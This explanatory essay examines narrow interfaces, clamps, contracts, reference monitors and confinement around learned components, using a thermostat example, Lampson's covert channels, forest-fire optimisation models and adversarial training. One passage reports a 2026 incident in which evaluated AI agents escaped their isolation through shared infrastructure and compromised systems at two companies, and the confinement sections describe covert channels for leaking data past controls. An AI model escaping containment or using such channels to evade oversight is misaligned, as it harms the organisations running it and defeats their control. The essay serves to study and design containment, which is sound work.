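# Narrow interfaces around learned components in AI systems

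## Modules, interfaces and confinement

Many AI systems contain a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It is usually a neural network, and engineers have no general way to predict what a large network will do on every input. One response is to surround the network with ordinary software and let only a few kinds of message or action pass between the two. Engineers can then reason about the whole system from what is allowed to pass, without examining the network's internals. Such designs appear in flight control, self-driving cars, software agents that run on language models, and programs that write mathematical proofs. They draw on fifty years of work on software structure and computer security. How much they achieve is disputed, because a system that withstands every disturbance its designers listed may be no safer,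 and perhaps more fragile, against other disturbances.

### Modules and what they hide

A *module* is a part of a system that one group of people can build and change on its own. An *interface* is the agreed set of messages or actions through which one module affects another. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small program that takes lines of text, rotates each line word by word, and lists all the rotations in alphabetical order. In the conventional division, each processing step is a module, and all the modules read the same table in memory, so anyone who changes how the lines are stored must change every module. In the other division, a single module holds the lines, and the others retrieve characters from it by line, word and position, so the same change requires changing only that module.

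Parnas called this criterion information hiding, and he chose each interface to reveal as little as possible about how its module worked. He also found a mistake in his own preferred design. Its interface fixed the order of the rotated lines, though no other module needed a fixed order. This ruled out versions of the program that produced the lines already sorted.

Parnas hid design decisions behind interfaces so that people could change them later. An interface is also useful when people cannot follow how the component behind it works. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines a neural network as layers of nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. Training sets the weights. Each step is simple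 arithmetic, but many layers together are highly non-linear, and altering an image too slightly for a person to see can change the network's answer.

A household example will serve for most of the ideas that follow. Suppose a heating system has a learned thermostat. A network reads the clock, the weather forecast and a record of when people are at home, and outputs a target temperature in degrees Celsius. A line of ordinary code then clamps the output:

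target = min(24, max(16, network output))

A clamp on the network's output keeps the boiler's target temperature between 16 and 24 degrees. If the network outputs 300, the boiler receives 24. This limit depends only on the clamp, so nobody has to inspect the network to verify it.

The *trusted base* is the set of parts that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Wagner, in *Design Patterns for Building Secure Systems*, calls a component trusted if it can violate the security goals by misbehaving. A component can be trusted in this sense without deserving trust. In the thermostat, the trusted base includes the clamp, the processor that runs it and the connection to the boiler, but not the network. The guarantee also depends on the network having no other route to the boiler. Even a base this small can contain a mistake. Computers use a special value, "not a number", for results such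 as zero divided by zero, and every greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. A clamp written as "if above 24, use 24; if below 16, use 16" would pass that value to the boiler unchanged.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) applies the same division to language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as opening files or sending messages. The paper treats the model as untrusted and assumes nothing about its behaviour. The trusted base contains the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the security policy and a *reference monitor*, which permits or rejects each action according to that policy. Every request must pass through the monitor, a condition called complete mediation. The monitor must also withstand hostile use by the model, just as an operating system must withstand malicious programs.

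### Bits, message types and actions

People call an interface narrow when it permits few bits, few message types or few actions, and it can be narrow in one sense and wide in another.

A message with n possible values carries at most log2(n) bits, because the receiver can use it to tell apart at most n cases. An approve-or-refuse answer therefore carries at most 1 bit. A target temperature in whole degrees from 16 to 24 has nine possible values, so it carries at most about 3.2 bits. The bound applies to each message, so k messages can carry k times as much. One yes-or-no answer a minute can carry up to 1,440 bits a day, enough for 180 characters of plain text. If the answer may fail to arrive, silence counts as a third value and the bound rises to about 1.6 bits per answer.

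The thermostat's interface has a single message type, "set the target", and no message that would unlock the front door. An interface whose only message is "send this text" also has a single type, but that message can carry an almost unlimited number of bits.

The clamp restricts actions but does little to limit how much information each message can carry. If the target temperature is sent as a standard 32-bit floating-point number, it can take about four million distinct values between 16 and 24, so each message can still carry 22 bits. Rounding to whole degrees would remove nearly 19 of those bits and barely affect the residents.

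Limiting the number of bits that cross an interface limits what the receiver can learn, but not what it does next. In 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million after a yes-or-no flag started software that nobody meant to run. According to *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, the firm had stopped using a function named Power Peg in 2003 but had left the code on its servers, where the flag could still start it. Knight then gave the flag a different meaning in new software, which it deployed incorrectly. In the first 45 minutes of trading on 1 August, according to the SEC, the American securities regulator, Knight's router sent out more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. No learned component was involved. A one-bit flag was enough to cause the loss because one of its values triggered a very large action. To judge how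 safe a narrow interface is, an engineer has to find the worst thing the receiver could do in response to each permitted value.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*Confinement* means limiting what a component can affect or reveal to what its interface allows. The clamp limits effects, but limiting what a component reveals is harder. The classic treatment is Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which considers a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data. The customer can stop the service from reading other files, but the problem is how to stop it from sending its owner the data it was given. Lampson noted that wrong results at least leave the customer with evidence for a complaint, while a leak generally leaves none.

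His first examples are obvious: the service remembers the data until its owner calls it, writes a file in the owner's directory, or sends the owner a message. The service can also encode data in the amount of the bill, because the owner must receive a copy. Strict rules on the form of bills reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits" but do not eliminate it. File locks can also leak data, because many systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The service opens a file or leaves it closed, and the owner's program learns one bit by trying to open the same file. Two more files act as clocks that keep the sender and receiver in step, which lets the service send a stream of bits. Finally, the service can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and a program running beside it can observe the machine speeding up and slowing down. That signal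 is noisy, but a suitable code transmits data reliably as long as the effect on performance is not exactly zero.

Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and *covert channels*, which nobody intended for communication, such as the load on the machine. Total isolation, under which the confined program may call no other program, would close them all. He judged this impractical, since even reading a file calls on the operating system. He instead proposed that any program the confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. For the bill and the machine load, he added a rule he named masking, under which the customer determines what goes into the channel. The customer works out the bill in advance from published prices. The operating system slows the program down or adds pointless disk accesses until the load matches what the customer specified.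 Where that takes too many resources, the customer can settle for a limit on the channel's capacity.

Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that system builders can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seems to reduce performance unreasonably. Lampson had already conceded a deeper difficulty, which is that the defender must list every channel before blocking it. He doubted that there is any rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. A proof of confinement therefore covers only the channels that the defender has listed.

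The thermostat can leak information even if no one intends it to. If the manufacturer's server logs the target temperature, a target of 16 degrees from nine to five every weekday reveals when the house is empty to anyone with access to the log. Rounding the temperature does not help, because the information is in the legitimate message. Researchers have since measured a related kind of leakage in networks that must pass their reasoning through named concepts. Confinement also fails when a program escapes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which agents under internal evaluation got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at both companies. Lampson's rule about called programs applies directly to such infrastructure, which must be trusted or confined too if a confined program can reach it.

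### Contracts and how they combine

An interface fixes which messages may pass. A *contract* adds what each side may count on. In the formulation of Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, a contract is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about the module's surroundings and G is what the module guarantees in return. Both are sets of runs, a run being one complete history of the values at the module's connections. A module whose possible runs form the set M satisfies the contract when

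M ∩ A ⊆ G

In words, the guarantee holds in every run of the module in which the assumption A holds. The contract does not constrain runs in which A fails, so a module can do something terrible in those runs and still satisfy it.

*Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares contracts to component datasheets. A designer analyses the system from the datasheets, and the analysis holds for the real system as long as each component meets its datasheet.

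Two modules fit together when the guarantee of one implies the assumption of the other. The clamp guarantees a target between 16 and 24 degrees. Suppose the boiler controller assumes a target between 10 and 30 degrees and, under that assumption, guarantees that the water in the pipes stays below 70 degrees. Since 16 to 24 lies inside 10 to 30, the clamp's guarantee implies the controller's assumption, and together they guarantee water below 70 degrees without further conditions on the network.

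Benveniste and colleagues give the general rule for contracts (A1, G1) and (A2, G2). The combined guarantee is G1 ∩ G2, and the combined assumption is

(A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2)

where ¬ means "all runs not in". The second term looks odd, and it is the one that makes the modules help each other. Take a run in which A1 holds and A2 does not. If G1 implies A2, then G1 must have failed in that run as well, so the run falls under the second term. Every run that satisfies A1 is therefore inside the combined assumption, and the outside world has only A1 left to provide.

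The reasoning fails when it is circular. Suppose two modules feed each other, each with the contract "if the input is 0, the output is 0". These contracts don't guarantee that both outputs are 0, because if both modules output 1 forever, both assumptions are false and both contracts still hold. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a software tool that computes combinations of contracts. The tool rejects a combination if the two modules drive each other's inputs and the assumptions of both depend on those inputs.

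### Guarantees with and without the network's cooperation

A worked example from Benveniste and colleagues illustrates a distinction that matters for every design with a learned component. A control unit should switch an output on only when two signals, a and b, are both on, but a faulty control unit ignores a. A monitoring unit between the control unit and the output forces the output off whenever the control unit signals "on" while a is off. Two contracts describe the system. The first assumes that the control unit has no fault and guarantees that the output equals "a and b". The second assumes that the monitor has no fault and guarantees that the output is never on while a is off.

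If a neural network replaces the control unit, the contract that rests on the monitor still holds whatever the network outputs, because it contains no assumption about the control unit. This is an *interface-level guarantee*, a property of the whole system that engineers can prove from what may cross the interface, without analysing the inside of the learned component. The other contract, under which the system does its job, is a *conditional guarantee*, which holds only if the network meets a contract of its own. In the thermostat, the guarantee that the target never exceeds 24 degrees depends only on the trusted base, while the guarantee that the bedroom is at 20 degrees when the residents wake requires the network to predict well.

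Interface-level guarantees fail when the trusted base fails. If the control unit and the monitor are both faulty, the output can be on while a is off. These guarantees also tend to guarantee little. The clamp's guarantee allows a target of 16 degrees through a January night, even in a house with a newborn baby. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that, for agents too, enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what the users wanted.

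If a second language model decides which of the first model's actions to allow, the protection holds whatever the first model outputs, but only if the second model judges correctly. This makes the guarantee conditional, though it is easily mistaken for one that the interface itself provides. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes such a trusted base as probabilistic and notes that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a policy correctly.

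Engineers support a guarantee in three main ways. They can prove mathematically, before use, that a property holds for every input in a stated set. During use, they can run a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks each state or output as it occurs and can block or replace it. They can also use a sample of cases to estimate, with a margin of error, how often the component fails. All three appear in the criteria that *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) collects from the literature.

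Proof is practical for the clamp, which is one line long, but much less so for networks. Huang and colleagues note that checking even simple relations between a network's inputs and outputs can be NP-hard, which means that no known method keeps computing time manageable in the worst case. According to Bensalem and colleagues, exact methods can handle either few neurons or changes to few of the inputs, while modern networks have millions or billions of neurons. They therefore favour statistical guarantees for the network itself. They want to bound the total probability of the inputs on which the network errs, with each input weighted by how often it arises in use. An estimate from one winter's data reflects that winter's pattern of use, so if the family starts working nights, the error rate can change even though the network has not.

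A runtime monitor avoids this dependence on past data, but it can check only what it can observe. It can easily compare a target temperature with 24, but to check whether a camera network has reported an aircraft's true position on the taxiway, it needs another source for that position. Engineers who want a guarantee in that case therefore have to write a contract for the network's errors and find a way to verify it.

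## The Internet's common layer and the forest model: robust to the expected, fragile to the rest

The less a contract requires of a module, the more kinds of module can fulfil it. The Internet is the best-known design built on a contract that requires little. One simple *protocol*, a set of rules for exchanging messages, lies between every kind of network below it and every application above it. The Internet has grown enormously with this design, but it has also been subject to attacks that its designers did not plan for. Some engineers and biologists think these facts are connected. In their view, the effort that makes a system robust to *anticipated perturbations*, the disturbances its designers named and designed for, also makes it fragile to *novel perturbations*, the ones they did not. The clearest argument for this view comes from a toy model of a forest fire.

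### The hourglass and the bow tie

Cablefax's *How the Internet's Architecture Got Its Hourglass Shape* divides the Internet into six layers. From top to bottom, they are applications such as the Firefox browser, application protocols such as HTTP for web pages, transport protocols such as TCP, network protocols such as IP (the Internet Protocol), data-link protocols such as Ethernet, and physical connections such as DSL. The layers near the top and bottom have many members, the transport layer has two, and the network layer has one. If each layer is drawn with a width proportional to its number of members, the diagram looks like an hourglass.

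IP carries a packet of data towards an address but does not guarantee that it arrives. TCP, which runs on the computers at the two ends, detects missing packets and sends them again. Having a single protocol in the middle saves engineers a lot of work. Adapting each of 1,000 applications to each of 20 kinds of network would take 20,000 adaptations. With IP in between, engineers need only 1,020, one for each application and one for each network.

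Biologists call the same shape, turned on its side, a bow tie. Tanaka, Csete and Doyle, in *Highly optimised global organisation of metabolic networks*, describe how bacteria break down many nutrients into 12 precursor molecules and then build the parts of the cell from them. A few carrier molecules, such as ATP, move energy and chemical groups in all of these reactions. Without shared precursors and carriers, each pairing of a nutrient with a product would need its own pathway, and the bacterium would need a far larger genome, far more complex enzymes, or both. Csete and Doyle (2004) describe another bow tie in the machinery that makes proteins, where a few universal enzyme modules and one genetic code turn many different genes into even more kinds of protein.

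A rule that everyone follows can increase the number of useful combinations. Doyle and Csete (2011), in *Architecture, constraints, and behavior*, illustrate this with a wardrobe containing ten garments of each of ten kinds. The rule "wear one of each kind, in its proper place" yields 10 billion outfits from these 100 garments. Without the rule, there are more than 10^30 ways to pick some of the garments, but nearly all of these selections are useless as outfits.

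Researchers disagree about why the hourglass appears. At the SIGCOMM conference in 2011, Saamer Akhshabi and Constantine Dovrolis presented a computer model in which competing protocols evolve into an hourglass. A programme co-chair reports in Boston University's *Hourglass paper at SIGCOMM ’11* (2011) that critics thought the model unrealistic and objected to building a model to produce an answer already known. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues give this objection some support in *Evolution of bow-tie architectures in biology* (2014), pointing out that the 2011 model assumes that protocols have fewer and fewer connections from one layer to the next, and that the hourglass follows directly from that assumption.

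Their own simulations concern how narrow a middle layer can be and still do its job. Each simulated network has several layers of nodes, and each node passes on a weighted sum of the values in the layer before. A goal matrix specifies how the outputs should depend on the inputs. Its *rank* is its number of linearly independent rows. If three outputs are all multiples of the same combination of inputs, the rank is 1, and a single number in the middle is enough to compute all three. If the outputs depend on three independent combinations, no network with only two numbers in the middle can compute them all correctly, because multiplying matrices cannot raise the rank.

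Friedlander and colleagues evolved networks with five layers of six nodes, 700 times for each goal. The middle layer never ended up narrower than the goal's rank. When mutations multiplied a connection by a random number, the layer ended up wider than the rank in about 20 per cent of runs and matched it in the rest. When mutations added a random number instead, it ended up wider in 94 to 97 per cent of runs. Whether a narrow middle evolves therefore depends on the kind of mutation as well as the task. The lower limit is exact only for linear networks, but it still gives a useful warning for learned components. If an interface is narrower than the task needs, the system cannot do the task, however good the network is.

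### What a weaker specification allows

Beck (2016), in *On the Hourglass Model*, turned the informal case for the hourglass into a theorem. The theorem concerns the *spanning layer*, a term Beck takes from Clark for a layer that gives programs above it their only access to the resources below it. IP is one example, and the set of calls programs make to the Unix operating system is arguably another. The layer's specification is a list of statements about its behavior. Specification S1 is weaker than S2 if the statements in S2 logically imply those in S1.

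Beck then defines two sets. The set pre(S) contains every lower service on top of which some acceptable program can implement S. The set post(S) contains every higher service that some acceptable program can build using S. The theorem is that if S1 is weaker than S2, then

post(S1) ⊆ post(S2) and pre(S1) ⊇ pre(S2)

Both halves follow from the definition of "weaker". A program that relies only on what S1 guarantees will also work on S2, which guarantees at least as much, so moving to the weaker specification can never add applications. A service that delivers S2 also delivers S1, so the move can never remove implementations. Beck only sketches the two lemmas behind the formal proof, but neither is surprising. The sets of applications and implementations need not change. *Exposed Buffer Architecture* (2022) notes that changing a layer's strength sometimes leaves one side of the hourglass unchanged.

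According to the first half of the theorem, a weaker middle layer supports fewer applications. Beck therefore argues that designers should begin by listing the applications they cannot do without. A specification is *minimally sufficient* if it supports all of them and no strictly weaker specification does. The theorem doesn't determine which applications belong on the list, and Beck regards that choice as the most consequential step. He suggests that this explains a long dispute among network engineers, in which one side resists adding any function to the middle of the network and the other wants the applications that such functions would support.

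In an AI system, the theorem describes when an engineer can replace one learned component with another. For the thermostat with its clamp, a weak specification requires only that the target stay between 16 and 24 degrees. A stronger one adds that the bedroom must be within half a degree of 20 when the residents wake. A boiler controller that assumes a target between 10 and 30 degrees works with either specification. A heating company that promises customers a warm bedroom when they wake needs the stronger one, and must test each new network against it before use.

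The weak specification needs no such test. Beck counts a lower service as an implementation if some acceptable program turns it into what the specification requires, and the clamp is such a program. With the clamp, every network, trained or untrained, implements "the target stays between 16 and 24", so the manufacturer can replace the network every week without proving the limit again.

Such a replacement preserves only what the specification states. Suppose the old network changed its target at most once an hour, which the specification didn't mention, and the boiler's valve lasted for years because of it. A new network that switches between 16 and 24 every minute meets the specification but wears out the valve. The manufacturer can strengthen the specification by limiting how often the target changes, and enforce the limit with another line of code. But someone first has to notice that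 the valve depended on the old behaviour, and the theorem doesn't help find such dependencies.

### Trusted users and reliable hardware

A specification also reflects assumptions about what may go wrong. Doyle and Csete argue that the designers of TCP/IP, the Internet's core protocols, wanted above all to withstand physical attacks on the hardware, and had in mind fairly small networks with trusted users and few applications. Doyle and Csete judge that the design met this goal brilliantly, but that conditions today are largely the opposite of those the designers expected. Hardware is now more reliable than software, software is more trustworthy than users, and the network is huge and carries every kind of application.

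The Internet is the clearest real case of a design that handled the perturbations its designers expected and then met others. It is weaker evidence that handling the expected ones caused the trouble with the rest, because the Internet would have acquired untrustworthy users whatever its protocols had been built to survive. Doyle and Csete trace problems with security and mobility to TCP/IP's lack of a modern scheme for naming and addressing machines. They regard this gap as too little layering, not as a fault of the narrow middle, so on their account the remedy is a better interface.

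They also argue that because everything depends on the common protocol in the middle layer, anyone who can exploit it can reach everything. Viruses reproduce by taking over the machinery cells use to make proteins, which works because that machinery is much the same in all cells. Tanaka and colleagues give a chemical example. Metabolism tolerates large swings in nutrient supply, but relatively small fluctuations in ATP are lethal. They add that the same architecture lets the cell regulate ATP tightly, so these fluctuations rarely happen.

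A shared middle layer is also hard to repair. Friedlander and colleagues observe that once a bow tie exists, a change to its core affects many processes at once. Narrow interfaces around networks can have the same problem. If the clamp in one thermostat mishandles the value "not a number", it overheats one house. If ten manufacturers copy that clamp's code, a single faulty sensor model could overheat thousands. The clamp is equally narrow in both cases, but the damage grows with the number of systems that share it.

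### Trees, sparks and firebreaks

In the model Carlson and Doyle present in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, a system can become robust to one disturbance only by becoming fragile to another. The examples above don't show that this trade-off is necessary. Carlson and Doyle use the term *highly optimised tolerance* for the condition of a system that design or evolution has tuned for high output in the presence of a known hazard.

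The model is a square lattice of 32 by 32 sites, each of which holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on the lattice. If it lands on an empty site, nothing burns. If it lands on a tree, the fire spreads to neighbouring trees and burns the entire connected cluster. The *yield* is the average fraction of the lattice that still has unburnt trees after the spark:

yield = density of trees − average fraction burnt

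The designer knows how likely a spark is at each site but not where the next one will land. In Carlson and Doyle's numerical example, most sparks land near one corner.

Random planting does badly. At low densities the clusters are small and little burns. Past a critical density, about 0.59 on a large square lattice, one cluster spans the forest. If that cluster covers a fraction P of the sites, a spark hits it with probability P and burns all of it, so the average loss is about P² of the sites. At a density of 0.8 nearly all the trees belong to the spanning cluster, so the yield is roughly 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16. The yield peaks near the critical density and falls towards zero as the forest fills up.

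A designer can do far better by choosing which sites to leave empty. Carlson and Doyle used a simple procedure that starts with an empty lattice and adds one tree at a time, always at the site that gives the highest expected yield. The density easily passes the critical value because the procedure leaves lines of empty sites that act as firebreaks. The yield rises above 0.9, so on average more than 920 of the 1,024 sites still have a tree after the spark. The firebreaks are close together where sparks are likely, so fires there stay small. Where sparks are rare, the procedure leaves few firebreaks and large unbroken patches of trees.

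Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derived how large the patches should be. They treated the forest as continuous and assumed a fixed cost per unit length of firebreak. In two dimensions, the best patch area is proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the local density of sparks. A place where sparks are eight times as likely should have patches a quarter of the area. The resulting fire sizes follow a power law, so very large fires are far more frequent than a bell curve would suggest, even when the designer's probabilities are exactly right.

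Carlson and Doyle then show that the optimised forest is vulnerable to a change in where sparks land. If sparks land uniformly over a forest designed for a bell-shaped distribution, the large patches receive sparks in proportion to their area, and the probability of a fire rises with its size instead of falling. A random forest performs much worse to begin with, but moving the sparks does not change its performance, because no part of it is on average better protected than any other.

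The optimised forest is also vulnerable to mistakes in construction. If a tree grows on one site meant to be part of a firebreak, fire passes through the gap into the next patch. In a random forest, a single extra tree makes no noticeable difference to the distribution of fires. Carlson and Doyle call the optimised forest "hypersensitive" to design flaws and unanticipated perturbations, and consider this sensitivity a more important sign of design than the power law.

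A clamp that lets "not a number" through has the same kind of gap as a firebreak with a tree in it. The mistake would not show in the clamp's usual performance, just as the tree makes no difference until a fire starts next to it.

### An illustration with two regions

A smaller example makes the arithmetic visible. It is an illustration and describes no real system. A forest has two regions. The next spark lands in region A with probability 0.9 and in region B with probability 0.1. The owner has four units of protection to divide between them, and a spark in a region with r units causes a loss of 1/r. The expected loss is

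0.9/rA + 0.1/rB, with rA + rB = 4

The expected loss is lowest when a little extra protection would reduce it equally in both regions, which happens when protection is proportional to the square root of the probability. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the best division is three units for A and one for B. The expected loss is then 0.9/3 + 0.1/1 = 0.40, compared with 0.50 for an even split.

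Suppose the probabilities swap, so that region B receives nine sparks in ten. The optimised design loses 0.1/3 + 0.9/1, or about 0.93. The even split still loses 0.50, because its loss does not depend on where the sparks land.

| Protection for A and B | Expected loss, probabilities as planned | Expected loss, probabilities swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 (optimum for the plan) | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| 2.5 and 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
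| 2 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The better design depends on how confident the owner is in the expected spark probabilities. The optimised split beats the even one when region A receives more than three quarters of the sparks. If the owner thinks the probabilities are either exactly as planned or exactly swapped, the even split is better once the chance of a swap exceeds about 19 per cent. An engineer who optimises against a list of expected disturbances is therefore relying on that list being right, and the possible gain here, 0.10, is small beside the possible extra loss of 0.43.

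### Backing off from the peak

The middle row of the table is the kind of compromise Carlson and Doyle recommend. They describe backing off from the peak yield to a somewhat lower tree density as common engineering practice. Their lower-density example has many isolated single trees in a checkerboard pattern where sparks are most likely. A designer can also accept a lower yield to plan for extra hazards, such as several sparks at once or gaps in the firebreaks. In the two-region forest, moving half a unit of protection increases the loss by less than 0.03 if the plan is right and reduces it by about 0.29 if the probabilities swap.

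Newman and colleagues replaced the goal of maximum average yield with a measure that penalises large losses more than proportionally. Its parameter α is 1 when the designer cares only about the average, and decreases as the designer becomes more averse to large losses. On a 128 by 128 lattice, the mean yield was 0.904 at α = 1, 0.900 at α = −3 and 0.888 at α = −5. The cautious designs lower the mean yield by less than two per cent, while greatly reducing the frequency of very large fires and eliminating the total loss of the forest.

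That result assumes that the sparks follow the expected distribution and that the firebreaks have no gaps. The paper only conjectures that a cautious design would also cope better with a different distribution of sparks and with construction flaws. Its reason is plausible: the largest patches are smaller, so a fire that reaches one, or leaks from one into another, burns less. The paper also cautions that a cautious design could require a larger sacrifice in other models.

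*Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) varies the forest model by dividing 128 by 128 sites among as many as 16,384 owners, each of whom plants for private benefit. Owners leave firebreaks on their own land to keep out fires from badly protected neighbours, including in places where a single planner would have none. With more owners, the firebreaks depend less on where lightning is likely. The paper reports that for some intermediate numbers of owners, the forest withstands the expected lightning and is "not very fragile to changes". When planting is free, total benefit declines only slightly as the number of owners first increases, especially if the lightning is not too concentrated. It collapses when there are thousands of owners.

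The severe fragility arises when a single planner maximizes one objective using one set of probabilities. Selfish and somewhat wasteful local planning removed much of that fragility, though no one intended it to. This weakens any claim that robustness must come with fragility.

### Networks trained against one kind of disturbance

Training a neural network also optimises it against a set of examples, so the forest model suggests that the network may be fragile to inputs unlike those examples. Doyle and Csete mention a precedent from control engineering, where a controller that is optimal on average against random noise added to its signals can be arbitrarily fragile to other uncertainties. Engineers developed robust control theory in response. It optimises the worst case over a set of disturbances, but the engineer still has to specify that set.

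The counterpart for neural networks is *adversarial training*. The engineer alters each training example in the most damaging way a chosen rule permits, and trains the network to answer correctly anyway. The rule might allow a small change to every pixel of an image, or a large change to a few pixels. A network that is robust to one kind of change may not be robust to the other, and sometimes no classifier can be robust to both.

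A constructed example shows why. A network takes 101 numbers as input and classifies them as A or B. In class A, the first number is 1 and the other hundred are each 0.1. In class B, the first is −1 and the others are each −0.1. An attacker may change either every number by up to 0.2 or a single number by up to 2.

A classifier that checks only the sign of the first number withstands the small changes, since 1 falls no lower than 0.8, but fails against the single large change, which can turn 1 into −1. A classifier that adds up the other hundred numbers withstands the large change, which reduces its total only from 10 to 8, but a hundred small changes can reduce that total to −10.

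No classifier can withstand both attacks. Consider an input whose first number is 0.8 and whose other numbers are all −0.1. The attacker can produce it from class A by lowering every number by 0.2, and from class B by raising the first number by 1.8. A classifier must give this input a single label, which will be wrong for one of the two classes it could have come from. With weaker attacks, where the attacker can change every number by only 0.05 or one number by only 0.5, a classifier that uses just the sign of the first number withstands both.

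Tramèr and Boneh proved in 2019, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, that such a trade-off must exist in a simple statistical model. They also trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, and none trained against several kinds of perturbation was as robust to each kind as a network trained against that kind alone. The experiments used small images and the networks of the time, so they are poor evidence of how large the gap is in current systems.

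The forest and the constructed classifier both face a trade-off, but for different reasons. The forest owner has limited protection, and more of it would help in both regions. The classifier faces two attacks that can lead to the same input, so neither more training nor a larger network would help. An engineer who finds that a learned component is fragile therefore needs to know which cause applies before deciding whether to put more resources into it.

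Both kinds of trade-off affect only the conditional guarantee of a warm bedroom, not the clamp's limit. A network trained to ignore small errors in the weather forecast may still choose a poor temperature if the forecast stops arriving.

### Components that decay behind protection

A protective layer may also change the component behind it, an effect the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank calls the *paradox of robustness*. In *Robustness and complexity*, Frank (2023) argues that when a system corrects the errors of its parts, each error does less harm, so the pressure to keep the parts reliable weakens. He imagines a body that gains an extra defence against cancer. Failures of an older defence then do less harm, so natural selection removes mutations in it less effectively, and it deteriorates over generations. Losing the new defence would then leave the body worse off than before it gained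 that defence.

Frank's best example comes from data storage. Computer makers once built expensive, highly reliable hard drives, because a drive that failed lost its data. Later they combined cheaper drives into arrays, in which a controller spreads partly redundant copies of the data over several drives. When one fails, a technician replaces it while the system keeps running, and the controller restores its contents from the others. Since a failed drive now causes little disruption, designers choose inexpensive drives that fail more often.

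Suppose a good drive has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year and a cheap one has a 5 per cent chance. Two cheap drives with full copies lose the data only if both fail. If their failures are independent and nobody replaces a failed drive, the chance of this is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, a quarter of the risk with one good drive. The calculation does not cover a power surge that destroys both drives at once, because those failures are not independent. If the controller stops making copies, the owner is relying on a single cheap drive, which is five times as likely to fail as the good one.

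Frank says the logic is so simple that it must be true, but asks whether it matters much. He finds it hard to give compelling examples from biology, because it is hard to observe protection arising and components then decaying. The disk array's history is documented, but its engineers knowingly chose cheaper drives, and the system as a whole became more reliable. The example therefore supports the claim that protection changes what is worth paying for in a component, but it does not establish that protected components decay unnoticed.

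A protective layer could make a learned component less reliable in two ways. Engineers may test a network less strictly because a monitor will catch its mistakes. Training may also leave the network worse at avoiding danger by itself, if the layer intervenes before the network's mistakes have consequences it could learn from. There is some evidence that learned controllers come to depend on such a layer. In the thermostat example, a network trained with the clamp in place gets the same result for a target of 24 and a target of 300. If nothing else in training penalises the higher number, the network won't learn to favour 24. Someone who later removes the clamp, or reuses the network in another product, may discover that its raw outputs were never sensible.

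### How far the analogies carry

Carlson and Doyle write that their model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system", and its predictions differ from data on forest fires. Newman and colleagues derive an exponent of −3/2 for the cumulative distribution of fire sizes in two dimensions. The exponent is about −1 in Carlson and Doyle's simulations and −1/2 in measurements of real forest fires, so real fires include relatively more large ones than the model predicts. Carlson and Doyle see the same combination of robustness and fragility in many engineered systems, including computer networks, which survive the loss of a router but are extremely sensitive to software bugs. These examples show that robustness and fragility occur together, but not whether one produced the other.

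Tests of the idea elsewhere face the same difficulty. In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) varied the parameters of three mathematical models of cell division to find which mechanisms were robust and which were fragile. They report that cancer drugs in clinical trials target some of the fragile mechanisms. This suggests that the pattern helps find weak points, but a researcher would need a less optimised cell for comparison to show that optimisation created them.

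The forest model establishes a trade-off when the designer has a fixed amount of protection and divides it according to how likely each disturbance seems. The conclusion weakens if either condition fails. With eight units of protection instead of four, an even split between the forest's two regions loses 0.25 wherever the sparks land, which is less than the four-unit optimum loses even under the spark distribution it was designed for. An owner who ignores the probabilities and minimises the worst-case loss chooses the even split, whose loss doesn't depend on where the sparks land.

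A narrow interface need not meet either condition. The clamp uses almost no resources, so it takes no protection away from anything else, and nobody chose its limits by estimating how often the network would output 300. Adding it makes the house no more likely to overheat under any disturbance, expected or not. The forest argument becomes relevant when the protection competes for something scarce. If a company spends most of a fixed testing budget on proving properties of the interface, it has less left for testing the network. A monitor that checks for five known faults may use computing time that a more general check would have needed.

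Narrow interfaces have a drawback that the forest model does not include. They rule out some actions, and a novel perturbation may make one of those actions the right one. If a storm cuts off fuel deliveries for two weeks in January, the best plan may be to hold the house at 8 degrees, which keeps the pipes from freezing and makes the fuel last. But the thermostat's interface does not allow requests below 16 degrees, so even a network that predicted the shortage perfectly could not carry out this plan, and the tank would run dry.

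The manufacturer could lower the limit to 5 degrees or add a "save fuel" message. Either change would let the network handle the storm, but it would also let a faulty network chill the house on an ordinary night, which the 16-degree limit prevented.

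## Learned controllers with a verified backup

The thermostat's clamp applies the same two limits at all times. A car with a fixed speed limit low enough to be safe beside a wall would be nearly useless on an empty road. The *Simplex architecture* makes the limit depend on the situation. An unverified controller drives as long as a simpler, verified backup could still keep the system safe. The backup takes over when the controller's next action would make that impossible.

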